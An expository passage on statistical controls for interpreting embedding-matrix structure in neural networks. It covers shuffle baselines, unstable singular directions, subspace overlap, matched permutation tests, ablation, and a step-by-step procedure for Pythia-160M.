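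In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) had to rule out phantom oscillations in their embeddings. They trained small networks to predict properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei, such as the binding energy that holds a nucleus together. The inputs were the numbers of protons and neutrons, and each number had its own learned vector, as a token does. In the first three principal components, the vectors formed a helix that followed the order of the numbers.

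The comparison case is modular (wrap-around) addition, where the purpose of the circle is known. The network places the numbers on a circle, averages the vectors of the two inputs, and gives the answer assigned to the sector containing the average. For example, the average of 2 and 4 lies in the same direction as the average of 1 and 5, and both pairs add up to 6. Researchers confirmed that the network works this way by feeding it a grid of artificial points from the plane of the first two principal components and recording its answer for each.

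Other experiments support this account. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), the embedding matrices of networks trained with different seeds each contained three or four strong waves. Removing the corresponding waves from the output scores made the networks worse than chance, while removing all the others improved them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) keeps or removes the strongest waves in the input weights, then repeats the test with the same number of randomly chosen waves, averaging the results over 20 draws. Without this random control, a drop in accuracy might only show that the network is fragile.

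The first of Kitouni and colleagues' two arguments about the nuclei is that the networks still predicted binding energy well when the researchers kept only a few leading components and set the rest to zero. The leading components therefore contain most of what the networks need, but this does not rule out phantom waves, because binding energy changes fairly smoothly with the number of protons and the leading components of any smooth sequence preserve its order.

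The second argument is stronger. The leading components for protons separate even from odd numbers, whereas in phantom waves the slowest-varying patterns come first. In a random walk through 118 proton numbers, the component that alternates at every step would account for about 0.01% of the variance, so it would not rank near the top. The even-odd split also makes physical sense because nuclei with even numbers of protons and neutrons are more tightly bound.

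The helix is harder to interpret. A similar spiral appeared when the researchers trained a network on binding energies from a standard textbook formula. Apart from its even-odd term, that formula contains nothing periodic, so the turns of the spiral can't come from a longer cycle in the data. But the network does seem to use the helix, and interventions are better evidence of this than the shape itself. Lengthening the helix shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened the curve of predicted energy.

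### Outliers that survive shuffling

Some singular values rise above the random bulk only because a few entries of the matrix are very large. Shuffling all the entries and recomputing the spectrum can reveal them. The shuffle keeps every value but destroys the relations between rows and columns, so an outlier that remains does not depend on which tokens share which directions.

Two artificial additions to a random table of GPT-2's shape illustrate this. As before, s is the standard deviation of the entries, and the bulk ends at about 252s.

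| What is added to the random table | Top singular value | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| One entry of 400s | 460s | 460s |
| A shared shift of 1,000 tokens by 46% of a typical row's length | 460s | 252s |

The two spectra are identical before shuffling, but only the second table contains a feature.

The shuffle also preserves the average of all the entries, and in a table this large an average of 1.3% of s is enough to create an outlier. Subtracting the mean row first avoids this. Shuffling the whole table evens out differences in row length, but a baseline that replaces each row with a random vector of the same length keeps them. In the earlier example where one token in ten had a row three times as long as the rest, this baseline would put the edge in the right place and remove the hundred or so false outliers.

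Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, use shuffling to look for damage from excessive training. They call the outliers that survive shuffling correlation traps, and link them to unusual entries and to a shift in the average weight. In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), they kept training a small transformer on modular addition long after it had learned the task. Its embedding matrix had no surviving outliers while the model was learning, or when its accuracy on new sums averaged 97%. The matrix had seven surviving outliers later, when accuracy had fallen to an average of 68%.

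No outliers survived shuffling at 97%, which supports the method, because networks that have mastered this task normally store the numbers as waves, and shuffling should destroy those. The seven later outliers show that an outlier can survive shuffling and still be a product of training. It may even affect the model's performance. When Prakash and Martin replaced individual outliers with random vectors, some replacements changed the test accuracy and others had almost no effect. A surviving outlier is therefore a reason to look for huge entries, but it doesn't prove that the direction is useless.

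### Axes that rotate freely

Directions with nearly equal singular values are unstable, even when the plane that contains them is not. Suppose that two components have variances of 1.00 and 0.98, so that their singular values differ by 1%. A disturbance that adds a covariance of ε between them rotates both by an angle φ, where

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2} .$$

With ε = 0.01, the axes rotate by 22.5 degrees. If the second variance were 0.5, the same disturbance would rotate them by only about one degree. Naming the axes of a pair with nearly equal variances is pointless, because removing a few tokens or training slightly longer could change them.

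Sampling theory puts the relative error of a component's variance at roughly √(2/N) for N independent samples, or 0.6% for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Tokens are not independent samples, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. In a random table of this shape, neighbouring variances in the bulk differ by less than 0.1% on average, which is smaller than the sampling error, so no individual bulk direction would be stable.

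*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) found that the principal components of embeddings learned for modular addition only loosely match the circles that the network learns. If two circles have similar sizes, the decomposition can return four components that each mix both circles. A researcher who knows the task can look directly for the sine and cosine waves that make up the circles, but nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model.

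The remedy is to compare whole subspaces. For two sets of k left singular vectors, $u_i$ and $w_j$, a suitable measure is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i,j} (u_i \cdot w_j)^2 ,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. If two runs contain the same plane but one has its axes turned by 45 degrees, each axis has a cosine of only 0.71 with its counterpart, yet the overlap is 1. The chance level for V centred tokens is k/(V − 1). For ten directions in GPT-2's vocabulary that is 0.02%, but for a plane through seven weekdays it is 33%.

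Comparisons between seeds should use the left singular vectors, because the right singular vectors depend on each run's internal coordinates. If a model has only one published run, researchers can split the vocabulary randomly in half, decompose each half and compare the right singular vectors, since both halves use the same coordinates.

A high overlap between seeds shows that the subspace does not come from the random starting values, but either features or token frequency could produce the overlap. A low overlap is harder to interpret, because runs can learn the same kind of structure in different subspaces. This happens in modular addition, where each seed can lead to different waves.

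### Labels matched for frequency and spelling

An ordinary permutation test repeatedly assigns the labels to tokens at random and counts how often the random labels fit as well as the real ones. It rules out chance but not confounding. Suppose a component has a correlation of 0.6 with log frequency and contains no other information about nouns. If plural nouns are rarer than singular ones by half a standard deviation of log frequency, the two groups will differ by 0.3 standard deviations along the component. With 1,000 nouns in each group, that difference is almost seven times its standard error, and practically no random labelling would match it.

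Shuffling labels only among tokens of similar frequency solves this problem. The random labels then keep the difference in frequency and also produce a gap of about 0.3. The same method works for row length, leading spaces and token type, which He and colleagues also matched in Pythia-160M.

Plural nouns usually end in "s", so a direction that separates "dogs" from "dog" may only detect a letter. Researchers can check this with plurals that don't end in "s", such as "children" and "mice", and singular nouns that do, such as "bus" and "gas". The plural feature for people that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia passes this check, because it responds to "women" and "children".

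Gupta and colleagues used a matched control that changed the interpretation of an earlier result. Earlier work had found that phrases such as "early morning" move the hidden state for a weekday towards the previous day, while late times move it towards the next. This suggested that positions between two days represent the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these systematic shifts, but clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those caused by phrases about time.

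### Removing directions and measuring the loss

A pattern that passes all these tests may still have no effect on the model's output. The simplest way to find out is to remove the direction. For component i, this means replacing the centred table E with

$$E - s_i u_i v_i^\top ,$$

adding the mean row back, and running the model on ordinary text to see how much its loss rises.

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tested how removing singular values from the attention and feed-forward matrices of Pythia-410M affects perplexity, the exponential of the loss. They did not test embeddings. They divided each matrix's singular values into ten groups by size, then removed one group at a time from all matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth always increased perplexity substantially. In the attention matrices that compute queries, keys and values, removing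 groups of smaller singular values had less effect. But in the two feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth increased perplexity more than removing groups from the middle.

Training had also pushed some of the smallest singular values in those matrices below the Marchenko–Pastur range, the random baseline. To check whether the corresponding directions were learned, Staats and colleagues compared the right singular vectors of the weights with the main directions of the activations entering each matrix. In one BERT matrix of width 768, vectors at both ends of the spectrum had a best match with a cosine above 0.5, while those in between had much lower values. By chance, the best of 768 matches would have a cosine of about 0.12.

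Their explanation is that a non-square matrix starts with all its singular values well above zero, so training can make a direction less important by shrinking it. The weakened direction then carries information, just as an amplified one does. The same could happen in an embedding matrix, which is far from square. In a table of GPT-2's shape, any direction with a singular value below 196s might have been weakened this way. They did not test this, because their removal experiments covered only attention and feed-forward matrices in Pythia and explicitly excluded the embedding weights in BERT.

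In the BERT experiments, the result also depended on when the values were removed. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values after BERT had been fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions sharply reduced its accuracy, but removing the same tenth before fine-tuning hardly changed it. Further training can evidently make up for the loss of these directions, so an effect in a finished model does not show that the model needed them to learn the task.

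Testing a direction by deleting it from an embedding matrix requires a fair comparison. A top direction with a singular value of 1,000 has about as much squared size as 20 typical bulk directions with singular values of 224, so deleting it should do more harm than deleting any one of them. A better control is to delete 20 random bulk directions. With tied weights, the researcher should edit the input and output copies separately, since a direction may matter for only one of them. If the unembedding matrix is separate, subtracting its mean row must leave the loss unchanged, which provides a convenient check of the code.

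The average loss can also hide the effect of removing a direction. If a direction encodes grammatical number, removing it should mainly affect the choice between words like "is" and "are", which might barely change the average over all text. Measuring the loss separately on such choices tests whether the direction has its proposed meaning, as well as how important it is.

### Circles with and without a use

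Removing a direction shows that it matters but not how the model uses it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. It found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and later converts 14 to February. The model does not move six places around a circle, even though its hidden states arrange the months in one.

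To show this, they copied part of the hidden state from the question about August into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then tended to output 14. If it had already computed a position on the circle, the copied part would have represented 2 or February. Across all the month questions, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and it never gave a month. The same 28 neurons in one layer did the addition for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

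This is strong evidence that a circle can be real without being part of the calculation it seems suited to. The circle may serve other purposes, because the model still has to recognise August as a month and name another. But it means evidence from small networks trained on modular addition does not carry over to a language model with a similar-looking plot.

The hidden states for the seven days of the week lie on a ring, but a smooth curve drawn through them gives no information about the space between them, so that space also needs to be tested. Gupta and colleagues moved the hidden state for one day halfway towards its neighbour and measured the hour that Llama-3.1-8B predicted for a train's departure. The prediction changed by about a minute. An equally large change along the direction that separates late times from early ones, with the part along the ring removed, shifted the prediction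 by one to two hours.

### A procedure for an open model

These tests work best in a fixed order, because later ones use the centring and component groupings from earlier ones. Pythia-160M is convenient for a first attempt because its developers published its training data and its checkpoints from step 0 onwards.

1. Count each token in the training data, set aside tokens that never occur, and subtract the mean row of the remaining table. This rules out the shared shift, and it keeps untrained rows from forming a group of their own.
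2. Compute the singular values and compare them with two baselines, the shuffled table and a table of random rows with the original lengths. Look below the bulk as well as above it. This rules out directions that depend only on huge entries or unequal row lengths.
3. Split the vocabulary in half at random several times and compare the leading subspaces. Treat components that rotate into one another as one block. This rules out interpretations of arbitrary axes.
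4. Choose the labels before looking at the components, and compare the best result over all components with the best result for shuffled labels. This rules out chance, including the extra chances that come from a long search.
5. Repeat the comparison with labels shuffled only among tokens of similar frequency, row length and type, and keep all spellings of a word together if a classifier is involved. This rules out the most likely confounders.
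6. For months, years or numbers, measure the distance from the last item to the first, and compare the components with those of a smooth table that has the same average similarity at each separation. This rules out phantom oscillations.
7. Run the same analysis on the step-0 checkpoint and, if possible, on a model trained with another seed. This rules out patterns left over from the random starting values.
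8. Remove the block from the table and compare the rise in loss with the rise after removing random directions of the same total size, both on general text and on the predictions that the feature should affect. This rules out structure that the model does not use.

The first six steps don't require running the model. Only the last can show whether the pattern affects what the model writes. A claim about a particular calculation, such as counting months around a circle, also requires changing the encoded value and testing whether the model gives the predicted new answer.
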